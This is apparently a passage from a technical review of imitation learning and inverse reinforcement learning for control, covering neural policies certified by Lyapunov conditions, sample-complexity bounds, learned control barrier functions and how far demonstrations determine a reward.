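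This is the opposite of the 2024 result, where the adversarial method had the lowest squared error. GAIL and AIRL are different algorithms, but the testing method probably matters too. Abyaneh and Lin scored the methods on demonstrations held back from training and averaged over 20 random seeds, whereas AIRL's 2024 result came from the best of five seeds on its own training data. AIRL's squared error may therefore not be as low in a stricter test.

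Newer IRL methods than AIRL also existed in 2024. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (Chen, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes adversarial training as unstable and highly sensitive to its settings. It points to non-adversarial methods such as IQ-Learn and f-IRL, which update the reward and the policy together. The paper's own algorithm, PIRO, limits each change to the reward. In theory, every update then makes the expert's behaviour more likely, provided that the policy for each reward is computed exactly. Chen and colleagues call this a stability guarantee, but it applies to the training process, not to the motion of the plant. A PIRO policy could therefore imitate handwriting better than an AIRL policy without any proof that the pen stops at the target.

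## Neural network policies trained under a stability condition

Behaviour cloning can also produce a policy with a stability certificate. The learner fits a neural network to the expert's control inputs, as in ordinary cloning, but may only return a network for which some Lyapunov function proves convergence. It does not infer a cost function, and the network computes control inputs without using the Lyapunov function.

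The expert is often a model predictive controller (MPC), which the network replaces to save computation. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) groups imitation learning and MPC approximation in one family of methods. The guarantees it lists for this family concern limits on states and inputs, whereas stability requires a condition on the network itself. The policy respects the limits either because the design leaves a margin for the learner's errors or because a projection corrects the policy's inputs.

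### Bounding the activation functions

A feedforward network alternates between multiplying a list of numbers by a matrix of weights and applying a fixed *activation function*, such as tanh, to each result. If the plant is linear, the activation functions are the only nonlinear part of the closed loop. The certificate replaces each activation function with an inequality that the function satisfies.

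Suppose a network with one neuron, u = −0.5 tanh(x), controls the plant x_{t+1} = 1.25x_t + u_t. Close to the target, the state shrinks by a quarter at each step. But the input never exceeds 0.5 in size, so the state grows if it starts more than about 1.92 from the target.

For any x, w = tanh(x) lies between 0 and x. This bound is too loose to prove stability, because it allows w = 0, and the plant is unstable without an input. But when |x| ≤ 1.5, w lies between 0.6x and x, so the next state lies between 0.75x and 0.95x, and V = x² decreases.

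With many neurons one can't check this by hand, but the same argument works in quadratic form. The bound on w says that

(w − 0.6x)(x − w) ≥ 0

which is called a *local sector constraint*. Add twice this quantity to the change in V over one step:

(1.25x − 0.5w)² − x² + 2(w − 0.6x)(x − w) = −0.6375x² + 1.95xw − 1.75w²

The right side is negative unless x and w are both zero. The added term is never negative for the real neuron, so the change in V must be negative. Checking that the right side is negative means checking that a 2 by 2 matrix is negative definite.

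In general, V = xᵀPx, and each neuron has its own constraint and its own multiplier in place of the 2. When the weights are fixed, the matrix is linear in P and the multipliers, so convex optimisation can search for them. The algorithm finds the range of each neuron's input by starting from a box that contains all allowed states and computing the largest and smallest values each layer can pass to the next.

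The local bounds hold only inside that box, so the proof covers only trajectories that start in an ellipsoid {xᵀPx ≤ 1} inside the allowed states. This ellipsoid is a certified part of the *region of attraction*, the set of states from which the closed loop converges.

### Alternating between the data and the certificate

Checking a trained network is a convex problem, but training one under this condition is not, because the condition multiplies P by the weights. *Imitation Learning with Stability and Safety Guarantees* (Yin, Seiler and colleagues, 2020) removes this obstacle with a change of variables called a *loop transformation*. In the one-neuron example, this means writing w = 0.8x + 0.2z, where z is some number no larger in size than x. The policy becomes u = −0.4x − 0.1z, a linear policy with a bounded error. The substitution that makes the stability condition convex for linear policies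 then also works for networks.

The learner minimises

η₁ × (imitation error) − η₂ × log det(P⁻¹)

where the second term rewards a large ellipsoid. The weights N must match a certified policy after the loop transformation. Yin and colleagues enforce this with ADMM, which Palan and colleagues used for linear policies. Here, one step trains N by gradient descent on the imitation error, and the next, which is convex, finds a certified policy close to N with a large ellipsoid. The price on any mismatch between the two rises until they nearly agree.

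They tested the scheme on three linear models, using networks with two layers of 10 or 16 neurons.

For an inverted pendulum, the expert was a model predictive controller. The certified ellipsoid nearly filled the box of allowed states, which extended to 2.5 radians from upright. However, the proof applies to the linearised pendulum, and at 2.5 radians the real gravitational torque is less than a quarter of its value in the linear model.

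In an example with an aircraft model, the expert was a linear-quadratic policy. Raising η₂ from 5 to 20 enlarged the ellipsoid but made the imitation less accurate. At both values, the ellipsoid was larger than the expert's. The model is stable without control, so a larger ellipsoid here shows only that the policy keeps the state within its limits from more starting points.

For steering a car, the expert was again an MPC. Raising η₂ from 100 to 500 increased det(P⁻¹) from 543 to 663. An ellipsoid's volume is proportional to the square root of this determinant, so the volume grew by only about 10 per cent. (Yin and colleagues describe the volume as proportional to the determinant itself.) The two ellipsoids have 47 and 52 per cent of the volume of the largest ellipsoid that would fit in the allowed box. The networks took about 0.01 seconds to simulate 500 steps, compared with 0.38 seconds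 for the MPC.

Any solution with no mismatch is certified, but the runs stopped with a mismatch of 0.17 for the pendulum, and 0.14 and 0.08 for the two car policies. Strictly, the matrix inequality then certifies a policy close to the network, not the network itself. An easy repair is to hold the final weights fixed and search again for P and the multipliers.

Two restrictions are harder to remove. First, Yin and colleagues set all the constant terms in the network to zero to keep the target an equilibrium. A tanh network without constant terms always gives opposite control inputs at opposite states, so it can't copy an expert who treats left and right differently. Second, the size of the network is limited. The number of unknowns in the convex step grows roughly with the square of the number of neurons, and the solver's computation grows with the cube of the number of unknowns, so doubling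 the neurons can multiply the computation by about 64.

*Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* (2026) applies the scheme to small power grids. *Two‑Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) trains networks without demonstrations, as Pauli and Barreau did, and reports certified regions 5 to 150,000 times larger in volume than those of its baselines.

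### A vehicle that imitates its model predictive controller

Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Aware Imitation Learning from Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control*, trained networks to steer a small vehicle around an indoor track at 0.15 metres per second. They changed both the measure of imitation error and the way training enforces the certificate.

Ordinary cloning penalises the difference between the network's steering angle and the MPC's. Vu and colleagues also penalise the resulting increase in the MPC's total cost, which they call the *Q-gap*. To compute it, they fix the network's angle as the first move in the MPC's problem and optimise the remaining moves. The Q-gap is zero only if the network's angle matches the MPC's.

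With a single steering input, the Q-gap is a constant times the squared steering error unless a limit on steering or position is active. It adds information only when a limit is active, because an error may then be harder to correct. Computing it requires the expert's cost function, which is available here because engineers wrote it.

The *certificate margin* is the negative of the largest eigenvalue of the stability matrix, and the network passes if the margin is positive. During training, the penalty −log(margin) grows without limit as the margin approaches zero. If an update still violates the certificate, a projection step searches for the nearest weights that satisfy it. If the search finds none, the method keeps the previous policy.

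They also use a certified form of DAgger, in which only a network that has passed the check may drive the vehicle to collect new states. The MPC labels these states and can take over if the vehicle gets into trouble.

| Controller | Lateral error (cm) | Steering error (degrees) | Q-gap | Steering change per step (degrees) | Certificate margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPC expert | 4.15 | – | – | 6.41 | – |
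| Cloning | 5.65 | 3.21 | 0.0216 | 0.61 | 0.0214 |
| Cloning, DAgger | 4.66 | 1.82 | 0.0097 | 1.06 | 0.0249 |
| Q-gap loss | 5.58 | 2.78 | 0.0152 | 0.81 | 0.0278 |
| Q-gap loss, DAgger | 3.94 | 2.61 | 0.0192 | 1.40 | 0.0307 |
| Both losses and barrier | 4.30 | 2.89 | 0.0350 | 7.67 | 0.0316 |
| Both losses and barrier, DAgger | 3.88 | 2.31 | 0.0165 | 2.00 | 0.0362 |

The full method's lateral error was 24 per cent lower than plain cloning's without DAgger and 17 per cent lower with it. The full method even followed the lane slightly better than the MPC did. DAgger helped all three kinds of network. The Q-gap results are less consistent. Cloning with DAgger had the smallest gap, although it was not trained on the gap, and the full method without DAgger had the largest. Vu and colleagues give one figure per controller and no variation between runs, so small differences may be due to chance.

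Plain cloning also passed the check, so every network in the comparison was certified and the table can't show what the certificate contributed. The margins are also hard to compare, because doubling P and all the multipliers doubles the margin without changing the network, and the training formulas set no upper limit on P or the multipliers.

A more basic problem is that the certificate uses the loose bound on each neuron, between zero and its input, which allows every neuron to output zero. As in the one-neuron example, the inequality can then hold only if the plant is stable without control. A car driving parallel to its lane but half a metre to one side keeps that offset if nobody steers. In the printed model, V does not change for that state and zero output, so the largest eigenvalue cannot be negative for any network. The reported margins must come from a different model or different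 bounds.

The network on the vehicle also differs from the one in the proof. It receives the previous steering angle and the curvature of the road ahead, but not the two error rates in the certified state. The experiment therefore gives evidence about imitation on a real vehicle, but it does not demonstrate certified stability. Local sector constraints like those of Yin and colleagues would remove the obstacle in the inequality, but they would not correct this mismatch.

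### Plants with infinitely many state variables

The temperature along a rod is a function of position, so no finite list of numbers describes it exactly. If a chemical reaction in the rod produces heat, the temperature can keep rising unless a controller acts at one end. Biazetto, Fiacchini and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning with Safety and L^2 Stability Certificates for Boundary Control*, split the temperature profile into wave-like components called modes. They keep the few modes that are unstable or decay slowly and train a network to imitate an MPC on those, using the approach of Yin and colleagues with a required rate of convergence.

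An input meant for the retained modes can also excite the omitted ones. *Stability-Certified Imitation Learning for Boundary Control of Reaction–Diffusion PDEs*, a follow-up by the same group (Biazetto, Fiacchini and colleagues, 2026), adds the omitted modes to the Lyapunov function, with less weight on the finest ones. This certifies local exponential stability for the full equation. The group also recomputes the certificate for the final fixed network and accepts the network only if every inequality holds. Evaluating the network takes about a thousandth as long as running the MPC.

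### Why small errors compound

So far, stability has been a property that the engineer wants for its own sake. It also affects how many demonstrations a learner needs.

Suppose a cloned policy picks a wrong action with probability ε at each of T steps, and each step from a mistake onward incurs a cost of up to 1. The policy makes εT mistakes on average, and each can affect about T/2 steps on average, so the expected total cost is at most about εT²/2. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (2026) credits Ross and Bagnell with the foundational analysis of this quadratic growth.

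That analysis suits discrete actions, which a learner can match exactly. A learned steering angle or torque is always slightly wrong, so the outcome depends on how the closed loop responds to small errors. On the plant x_{t+1} = 1.25x_t + u_t, an expert with gain −0.5 shrinks every deviation to three quarters of its size at each step. If a clone's input is within 0.01 of the expert's at every state, its path never strays more than 0.04 from the expert's. But at states the demonstrations don't cover, the clone may respond too weakly, and a deviation can then grow.

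### How stability limits the data needed

Stephen Tu and colleagues, in *On the Sample Complexity of Stability Constrained Imitation Learning*, proved how much data is enough when the learned policy must satisfy a stability condition. They use *incremental gain stability*, which bounds the total distance between two trajectories in terms of their initial distance and the total disturbance to one of them. A number a ≥ 1 describes how quickly trajectories approach each other. Contracting systems, where the distance shrinks exponentially, have a = 1, and slower convergence gives a larger a.

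Their theorem for behaviour cloning assumes the following:

- The plant is known, and the expert's closed loop has incremental gain stability with parameter a.
- The learner chooses from a convex class of smooth policies with q parameters, and this class contains the expert's policy.
- The chosen policy matches the expert on all the training data, and its own closed loop satisfies the same stability condition.
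- Starting states are bounded, and the number m of demonstrations is large enough relative to q and T.

Then, with probability at least 1 − e^(−q), the expected total difference between the learner's and the expert's inputs, measured along the learner's own trajectories, is at most a constant times

T^(1 − 1/a²) × (q/m)^(1/(2a))

For a contracting system, the number of demonstrations needed for a total error of ε grows as q/ε², regardless of the task length T. For a system that converges more slowly, with a = 2, the number grows as T³/ε⁴, so a task twice as long needs eight times as many demonstrations.

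An example from the same paper shows why the learned policy needs the constraint even when the expert is stable. Without an input, the plant doubles each of two state variables at every step, and the expert brings both to zero in one step. Each demonstration starts along the first variable with probability 1 − 1/m and along the second with probability 1/m. For large m, there is at least an 18 per cent chance that all m demonstrations start along the first. A clone can then fit every demonstration perfectly and leave the second variable uncontrolled. When a run of the clone starts along the second variable, the state doubles at every step, so the expected error grows exponentially with T. A learner that must stabilise the known plant cannot return this clone.

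In simulation, Tu and colleagues added a penalty for violating the stability condition. The penalty encourages stability but doesn't prove it. They used 250 demonstrations of a plant with ten states. The penalty cut the clone's median distance from the expert's final state from 0.34 to 0.15 when the expert's closed loop converged fastest, but only from 2.07 to 1.90 when it converged slowest. For a simulated four-legged robot, they left the constraint out and relied on having enough data.

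The theorem's condition is also stronger than the existence of a Lyapunov function for the target. With the networks of Yin and colleagues, the system provably reaches the target from inside the ellipsoid, but their certificate does not show how quickly two trajectories approach each other. The certificate rules out exponential growth within the ellipsoid, but does not by itself give the theorem's bound on the number of demonstrations.

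### When the plant is unknown

The theorem of Simchowitz and colleagues seems to support the opposite conclusion. Even when the plant is stable both without control and under a smooth, deterministic expert, the errors of a smooth, deterministic imitator can grow exponentially with the horizon T. This holds for a strong form of stability, in which any two trajectories approach each other exponentially. Adding state-independent noise to the policy does not help.

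The result limits the policy regardless of which algorithm produced it, so it applies to IRL as well as cloning, unless the IRL method can try out policies on the plant. If the plant may be unstable without control, a further theorem shows that no algorithm that learns only from the expert's trajectories can avoid exponential error, whatever kind of policy it produces.

The two sets of theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions about what the learner knows. In both, the expert's closed loop brings trajectories together. Tu and colleagues also require this of the learned policy, which a learner can check only if it knows the plant. In the problems of Simchowitz and colleagues, the learner can't tell which of two plants it has, so it can't impose this constraint. A certificate thus helps learning in practice because it draws on the plant model, which contains information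 that the demonstrations lack.

Without a model, one can change the policy or the data. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* proves that committing to sufficiently long sequences of actions prevents errors from growing exponentially if the plant is stable without control. The policy does not react to the state during each sequence, so its errors can't compound through feedback, and their effects on the plant have time to decay. For unstable plants, the expert can add random noise to some demonstrations, which shows the learner how to recover from small deviations. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) instead discretizes continuous actions and controls the resulting error.

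Engineers usually have a model that is partly wrong. In *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning*, Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues (2025) point out that even a perfect copy of the expert's policy drifts into unfamiliar states if the real plant differs from the model or random disturbances act on it. Their method penalises imitation errors that the modelled plant would amplify during training, then uses an adaptive controller to adjust the inputs so that the real plant behaves more like the model. The controller needs no retraining, and it bounds how far the distribution of real trajectories can move from the one the policy was trained for.

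## Barrier functions learned from safe demonstrations

A stability certificate proves that a system reaches its target, but it does not rule out a collision on the way. A *control barrier function* proves that a controller can keep the state inside a safe set, whether or not the state converges. Binny and colleagues trained a barrier function alongside a stable motion plan, for known obstacles. Other researchers learn barrier functions from safe expert demonstrations, and one recent method does this within inverse reinforcement learning.

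### The barrier condition

Let h be a function that is zero or positive on the set to be certified and negative outside it. It is a control barrier function if, at every state, some allowed input u satisfies

∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x))

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The left side is the rate of change of h. According to *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control* (2026), engineers most often choose α(h) = γh with a positive constant γ. The function h may then fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero, and on the boundary it may not fall at all. A sufficiently smooth policy that meets the condition never leaves the set.

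If the plant is dx/dt = x + u and x must stay between −1 and 1, a suitable barrier function is h = 1 − x². With γ = 1, the barrier condition at x = 0.5 is u ≤ 0.25, which lets the state move outwards at a speed of up to 0.75. For V = x² to fall there, u must be below −0.5, so the state has to move inwards. At x = 1 the barrier condition tightens to u ≤ −1, so the control must at least cancel the drift. The policy u = −x keeps the state where it starts, so it is safe from every starting point in the set but not asymptotically stable.

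A CLF can also prove safety, because the state can't leave a level set {V ≤ c}. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) calls this overly restrictive, because the state also can't leave any smaller level set it enters. The barrier condition is much less demanding. The paper states that if any policy keeps the state inside a bounded safe set with a regular boundary, h satisfies the condition for some α.

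Engineers mostly use h as a *safety filter*, which changes another policy's input as little as possible to meet the condition. In the example, if the other policy's input is zero, the filter does nothing until x reaches about 0.58. It then pushes back increasingly hard, and the state approaches 1 without crossing it.

Input limits can shrink the certifiable set. If the motor supplies at most 0.5 in either direction, it cannot overcome the drift once |x| exceeds 0.5, and |x| eventually passes 1. The largest set with a valid barrier function is then |x| ≤ 0.5.

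### How dense demonstrations turn a fit into a proof

Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, assume that the learner knows f, g and the geometric limits on the state, and has recorded states and inputs from a safe expert. No recording shows an unsafe state, so the learner invents some. It draws a ball of radius ε around each recorded state, calls the union of the balls D, and labels points in a thin layer around D as unsafe. It then looks for the smoothest h that meets three conditions, here with the margins from their main test:

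- h is at least 0.1 at the recorded states, except those close to the layer, where h needs room to fall.
- h is at most −0.3 at the invented points.
- q(x) = ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) + α(h(x)) is at least 0.01 at each recorded state, where u is the recorded input.

As in the search by Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan, the recorded input must satisfy the barrier condition, rather than just *some* input. The problem is therefore convex if α is linear and h is a weighted sum of fixed functions.

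The margins extend the conditions from the data points to the states between them, by the same reasoning Tesfazgi and colleagues applied to their grid. If q changes by at most L per unit of distance, the barrier condition holds on all of D when ε is at most 0.01/L. A similar bound keeps h negative throughout the layer, so the certified set lies inside D.

Robey and colleagues checked these conditions on a plant with two states, using data with ε of about 0.017. With this ε, the slope of q may be at most 0.6 at a point where q only just reaches 0.01. Every condition held, but they measured the slopes at the data points, and a function can be steeper elsewhere in the ball. They also derived upper bounds on the slopes for the type of function they used, which would complete the proof if they are tight enough.

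The certified set was much smaller than the true safe set. Safety required only that x₁ and x₂ stay below 1, but the expert circled the origin at a distance of about 0.3, and the learner certified a ring between radii 0.23 and 0.4. It treated the centre as unsafe, although the plant settles there when the input is zero. Robey and colleagues suggest leaving out invented points in a region that the certified set encloses, because a trajectory cannot leave that region without first crossing the certified set.

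Dense data, like a grid, become impractical with many state variables. At the spacing used in this test, covering a region one unit wide takes about 3,600 points with two state variables and 47 billion with six.

Their other test had six state variables, the positions and headings of two aircraft that must not collide. They trained neural networks on data from a simulated expert and from people who steered the aircraft in a browser game. Both networks prevented collisions from every starting position tested. However, Robey and colleagues did not check their theorem's conditions for this test, and sampling was the only general way they knew to bound how fast a network's gradient changes.

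Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations*, extended the theory to cover errors in the plant model and the measurements. They tested it in a driving simulator with camera images as input.

### Inferring which states the expert avoided

Labelling everything just outside the data as unsafe confuses places the expert avoided with places the expert had no reason to visit. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) separates the two with a reference controller that does the task but ignores safety. If this controller goes straight through a region that the expert goes around, the region is probably unsafe.

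*Inverse constraint learning* applies this idea systematically. It resembles IRL, except that the learner already knows the goal and infers the limits the expert respects while pursuing it:

1. Run the reference controller, changing its inputs where they would violate the current estimate of the constraint.
2. Train a neural network to tell the states it visits from the expert's, and use the result as the new estimate.
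3. Repeat, then use the final network to label a new set of states and train a barrier function on the labels.

*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proved that an ideal version of this procedure finds all states from which failure is inevitable, not only the failures. With the weak motor above, it would mark everything beyond 0.5 as unsafe, although failure means passing 1. This is the right set for a barrier function to exclude. The theorem assumes perfect optimisation and an expert whose runs cover every state from which failure is avoidable. If the expert makes a detour for a reason unrelated to safety, the inferred set is too large.

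Yang and Sibai tested the learned barriers as safety filters in simulation. The collision rate was zero for a point robot passing an obstacle, 0.2 per cent for a pendulum, 1.8 per cent for a car at fixed speed and 17.1 per cent for a quadrotor that had to stay off the ground. Training on true labels reduced the quadrotor's rate to 1.5 per cent, so most of its collisions came from errors in the inferred labels. A slower version of the algorithm, which retrains the barrier in every round, reduced the quadrotor's rate to 9.3 per cent. With the method of Lindemann and colleagues, the quadrotor collided in 75 per cent of runs.

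Yang and Sibai acknowledge that neural barriers of this kind are not guaranteed to be correct. Their results are also sensitive to the threshold that separates safe labels from unsafe ones.

### A barrier function as the discriminator

Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation*, learn the barrier inside IRL itself, from recorded states without inputs or safety labels. They build on adversarial methods such as AIRL, which compute the reward from a discriminator. Ordinarily the discriminator can be any function of the current state s and the next state s′. They restrict it to the form

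q(s, s′) = h(s′) − h(s) + α(h(s))

The barrier condition in discrete time is q ≥ 0. With α(h) = κh and κ between 0 and 1, it requires h(s′) to be at least (1 − κ)h(s), so a non-negative h stays non-negative. The inferred cost is thus a barrier condition with its sign reversed, and IRL searches only among such functions.

Training h aims to raise the average of q on the expert's transitions relative to the learner's, to keep the slope of q close to 1, which stabilises adversarial training, and to push h above zero on the expert's states and below zero on the learner's. The printed formula for the last goal stops correcting an expert state once h is far enough below zero there, which is where the error is largest. The usual hinge penalty would correct such states. The rest of the training loop is the usual adversarial one, with a reward computed from q.

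Vishwakarma and colleagues added the restriction to GAIL, AIRL and MPAIL. MPAIL uses a planner instead of a learned policy. At each step, the planner uses a model of the vehicle to simulate 512 input sequences 11 steps ahead.

In simulation, a small car had to cross a maze whose walls moved during training, and the test added a wall in a new place. The hardware test began with recordings of a real car's positions in a room without obstacles. Training then took place in simulation with randomly placed obstacles, and the result ran on the car without further training. Each method had five trials in each of four obstacle layouts.

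| Method | Collisions, simulation | Reward, simulation | Collisions, real car | Reached goal, real car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 20.5% | −0.03 | 10 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GAIL with barrier | 0% | 0.30 | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| AIRL | 0% | 0.25 | not tested | not tested |
| AIRL with barrier | 0% | 0.26 | not tested | not tested |
| MPAIL | 12.3% | 0.46 | 6 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| MPAIL with barrier | 0% | 0.34 | 0 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

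The hardware result for MPAIL is the most impressive, because the version with a barrier avoided the obstacles and usually reached the goal. GAIL with a barrier avoided collisions but almost never reached the goal. However, even if the trials were independent, zero collisions in 20 trials is consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

AIRL without a barrier had no collisions in simulation. During training, it also earned more reward and violated the constraints less often than AIRL with a barrier. Vishwakarma and colleagues attribute this to AIRL's reward structure, but they also say that MPAIL shares this structure, and MPAIL collided in 12.3 per cent of runs.

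The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the barrier form either. The barrier versions used a different loss function and different network settings. The barrier version of MPAIL also trained on a store of 200,000 past transitions, while plain MPAIL used only recent ones. An unrestricted discriminator with the same loss and store would have been a better baseline.

### Rewarding the barrier condition does not enforce it

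Vishwakarma and colleagues prove that their objective is a special case of a general form of IRL, provided the allowed costs form a closed convex set. They admit that their neural networks may not meet this requirement. They do not prove that h is a valid barrier function or that the learned behaviour is safe.

The main difficulty is that the learner maximises total reward, whereas a barrier condition has to hold at every step. Suppose κ = 0.5 and the reward is q. A path on which h goes from 0.5 to −0.1 and then to 0.9 earns −0.35 on the first step and 0.95 on the second, for a total of 0.60. Staying where h is 0.5 for two steps earns 0.50. The learner therefore chooses the first path, even though it violates the condition and passes through a state that is unsafe according to h. A safety filter with the same h would forbid that first step.

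Treating all the learner's data as unsafe causes another problem. The assumption is roughly right early in training, but a learner that imitates well visits the same states as the expert. Those states are then labelled both safe and unsafe, so the data no longer determine the sign of h. The store of past transitions helps because it still contains old collisions. But it also contains harmless detours, and Vishwakarma and colleagues warn that their method can suppress safe behaviour the expert happened not to show.

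They report that the discriminator's outputs in the training maze stayed between −0.5 and 0. If these are values of q, the learner's steps violated the barrier condition or only just met it. If they are values of h, the states lay outside the safe set or on its boundary. The learner also has to hit obstacles to learn about them, so collisions accumulated throughout training.

An occupancy signal explains the method's success with new obstacles more simply than an inferred notion of safety does. Along with the car's position, h receives this signal, which shows whether the map cell under the car is occupied. The real expert drove in an empty room, so the signal was always off in the demonstrations and came on only when the learner ran into something. The discriminator can therefore learn to treat occupied cells as dangerous, wherever the obstacle stands. The planner looks ahead by checking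 which cells each input sequence would reach.

These inputs don't include speed or heading, so h is the same for a parked car and for a car at the same place heading for a wall at full speed, even though the moving car may be unable to avoid the wall. This matters little for a slow car that can stop almost at once, but it would prevent h from certifying that a fast car is safe.

A proof would require checking the condition at every state. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, do this for trained networks by dividing the state space into small pieces and bounding the network and its gradient on each. Verification took between 1.7 seconds and 36 minutes for networks with two layers of 64 neurons, and 145 seconds for one with layers of 128, 256 and 128. The discriminators Vishwakarma and colleagues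 use in the maze have three layers of 64 neurons, so their size is probably not what prevents a proof.

But the check also needs the plant's equations, the input limits and an explicit description of the safe set. An engineer could supply the equations and input limits for a small car. Without a description of the safe set, the check could prove at most that the car can stay where h is non-negative, not that this region is free of obstacles.

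## What a learned certificate says about intent and whether it transfers

Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world. Because the tax has hardly varied, a statistical model of what Danes buy under it is little help in predicting what they would buy without it. Gillingham and colleagues instead estimated drivers' preferences from their choices, then computed how people with those preferences would behave under other taxes. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this example to explain why one would infer preferences even though a model of behaviour is easier to fit. The extra effort is justified if preferences stay the same when circumstances change.

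In the arm and cup example, the new circumstances might be a heavier cup or a different arm. A CLF learned from the old demonstrations can replace an inferred cost only if it identifies what the demonstrator wanted and remains useful on the new plant.

### The claim that a CLF encodes preferences

Tesfazgi and colleagues argue that the fitted control Lyapunov function (CLF), V, reflects the demonstrator's preferences. They reason that, by inverse optimality, limiting the search to CLFs excludes no preferences, and that V's policy reproduces the demonstrations as closely as possible. They concede that V is generally not an optimal value function.

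The first step shows that a CLF *can* represent any preference, but not that a given CLF picks one out. In their 2021 paper, Tesfazgi and colleagues add that every such function is optimal for a continuum of costs with different optimal policies. They mean this as a point in favour of flexibility, but it also means that V alone leaves the cost open. On dx/dt = x + u, for example, V = x² is the value function of both

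- 2x² + ¼u², with optimal gain 4;
- x² + ⅓u², with optimal gain 3.

The first demonstrator weighs squared distance against squared effort at 8 to 1 and the second at 3 to 1, yet they have the same V.

The second step is flawed because the same reasoning would apply to a behaviour clone. A clone also reproduces the demonstrations as closely as it can, but nobody would say that its network weights therefore encode what the demonstrator wanted.

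The policy and V together determine a cost, but the policy alone fits many pairs of value function and cost, as u = −3x did. V does give a compact description of the motion. If a plant has no drift and effort is penalized equally in every direction, the expert moves at right angles to the contours of V. The contours therefore show a detour around the table's edge, but not whether the expert was avoiding the edge or just preferred a curved path.

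### What demonstrations determine about a reward

IRL has a similar problem. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, determined exactly how much a policy reveals about a reward when there are finitely many states and actions. An ordinary optimal agent always takes the best action, which shows that it is best but not by how much. They therefore study agents that receive a bonus of τ times the entropy of their choices. Such an agent sometimes takes every action, but takes better actions exponentially more often, so the frequencies carry information about how much better one action is than another.

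Even so, the reward is not determined. Let π(a|s) be the probability of action a in state s, P(s′|s,a) the probability that s′ comes next, and γ the discount factor. For *any* function v of the state, there is exactly one reward under which the agent follows π and has value function v:

r(s,a) = τ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′)

where the sum runs over the next states s′. With 100 states and 4 actions, the reward has 400 entries. The policy supplies only 300 independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. The other 100 are the values v(s), and the demonstrations leave all of them free.

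An older result explains part of this freedom. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell showed that adding γΥ(s′) − Υ(s) to a reward, which they called *shaping*, never changes which policies are optimal, for any function Υ and any dynamics. Along a run the additions cancel, except for −Υ at the starting state, which the agent can't influence. The free part of the formula above looks similar, but v(s′) appears only as an average over the next states under the *observed* dynamics. If the dynamics change, the average is wrong and the terms no longer cancel.

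On the scalar plant dx/dt = x + u, the cost 3x² + u² has an optimal gain of 3. Adding 2x(x + u) to the cost leaves that gain unchanged, because on this plant the added term is the rate of change of x², so it totals −x₀² over any run that ends at zero, whatever the input. If the drift doubles, so that dx/dt = 2x + u, the optimal gain becomes 4.65 under the original cost and 4.24 under the altered one, while a clone would stay at 3. All three policies stabilise the new plant, but at most one can match what the expert would do there.

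Some of the ambiguity is harmless. The other cost that fits u = −3x, 2x⁴ + (2/3)x²u², has the same ratio of state cost to effort weight as 3x² + u² at every state. With one state variable, this ratio and the plant determine the optimal policy. The two costs therefore give the same optimal policy for every scalar plant, and an engineer who works only with such plants does not need to know which cost is true.

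At the other extreme, a reward can fit the demonstrations perfectly and be useless under other dynamics. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that behaviour cloning by maximum likelihood is equivalent to a standard form of IRL in which the candidate rewards are τ log π(a|s), which is the formula above with v = 0. Under any other dynamics, the value function is still zero everywhere, so the best policy is still π and the learner keeps copying what the expert did under the original dynamics.

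They also prove that for rewards linear in known features, the squared error in the weights estimated from n demonstrations falls in proportion to 1/n. But their error measure ignores directions in which changing the weights does not affect the policy, and no number of demonstrations in one environment reduces the error in those directions.

### Demonstrations in more than one environment

Observing the expert in a second environment can help identify the reward. In the scalar example, seeing the expert once on the plant with doubled drift would distinguish a gain of 4.65 from one of 4.24. Cao and colleagues prove that, in their setting, if the same reward governs behaviour in two environments with sufficiently different dynamics or discount factors, the two policies determine that reward up to an added constant. They warn that if the environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated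 policies lead to large errors in the reward.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm for choosing the environments in which to collect demonstrations. It is meant for cases where changing the environment is easy but demonstrations are hard to obtain, as when a laboratory can vary the mass or friction of an object but needs a skilled operator for every recording. The algorithm first goes through all the available dynamics in turn until it has a rough estimate of the reward. It then requests demonstrations under the dynamics where the optimal policy is most sensitive to the parts of the reward that are most uncertain.

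The loss from using the learned reward in the worst of the available environments has an upper bound that falls roughly as 1/n with n rounds of demonstrations. This rate doesn't depend on the number of environments, although the bound on the length of the first phase does. In environments outside the set, some error may remain however much data is added. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the baselines to learn an equally transferable reward. The theory assumes that the reward is linear in known features and that the expert is optimal, with a known degree of randomness. If the expert is suboptimal, the bound grows with the degree of suboptimality.

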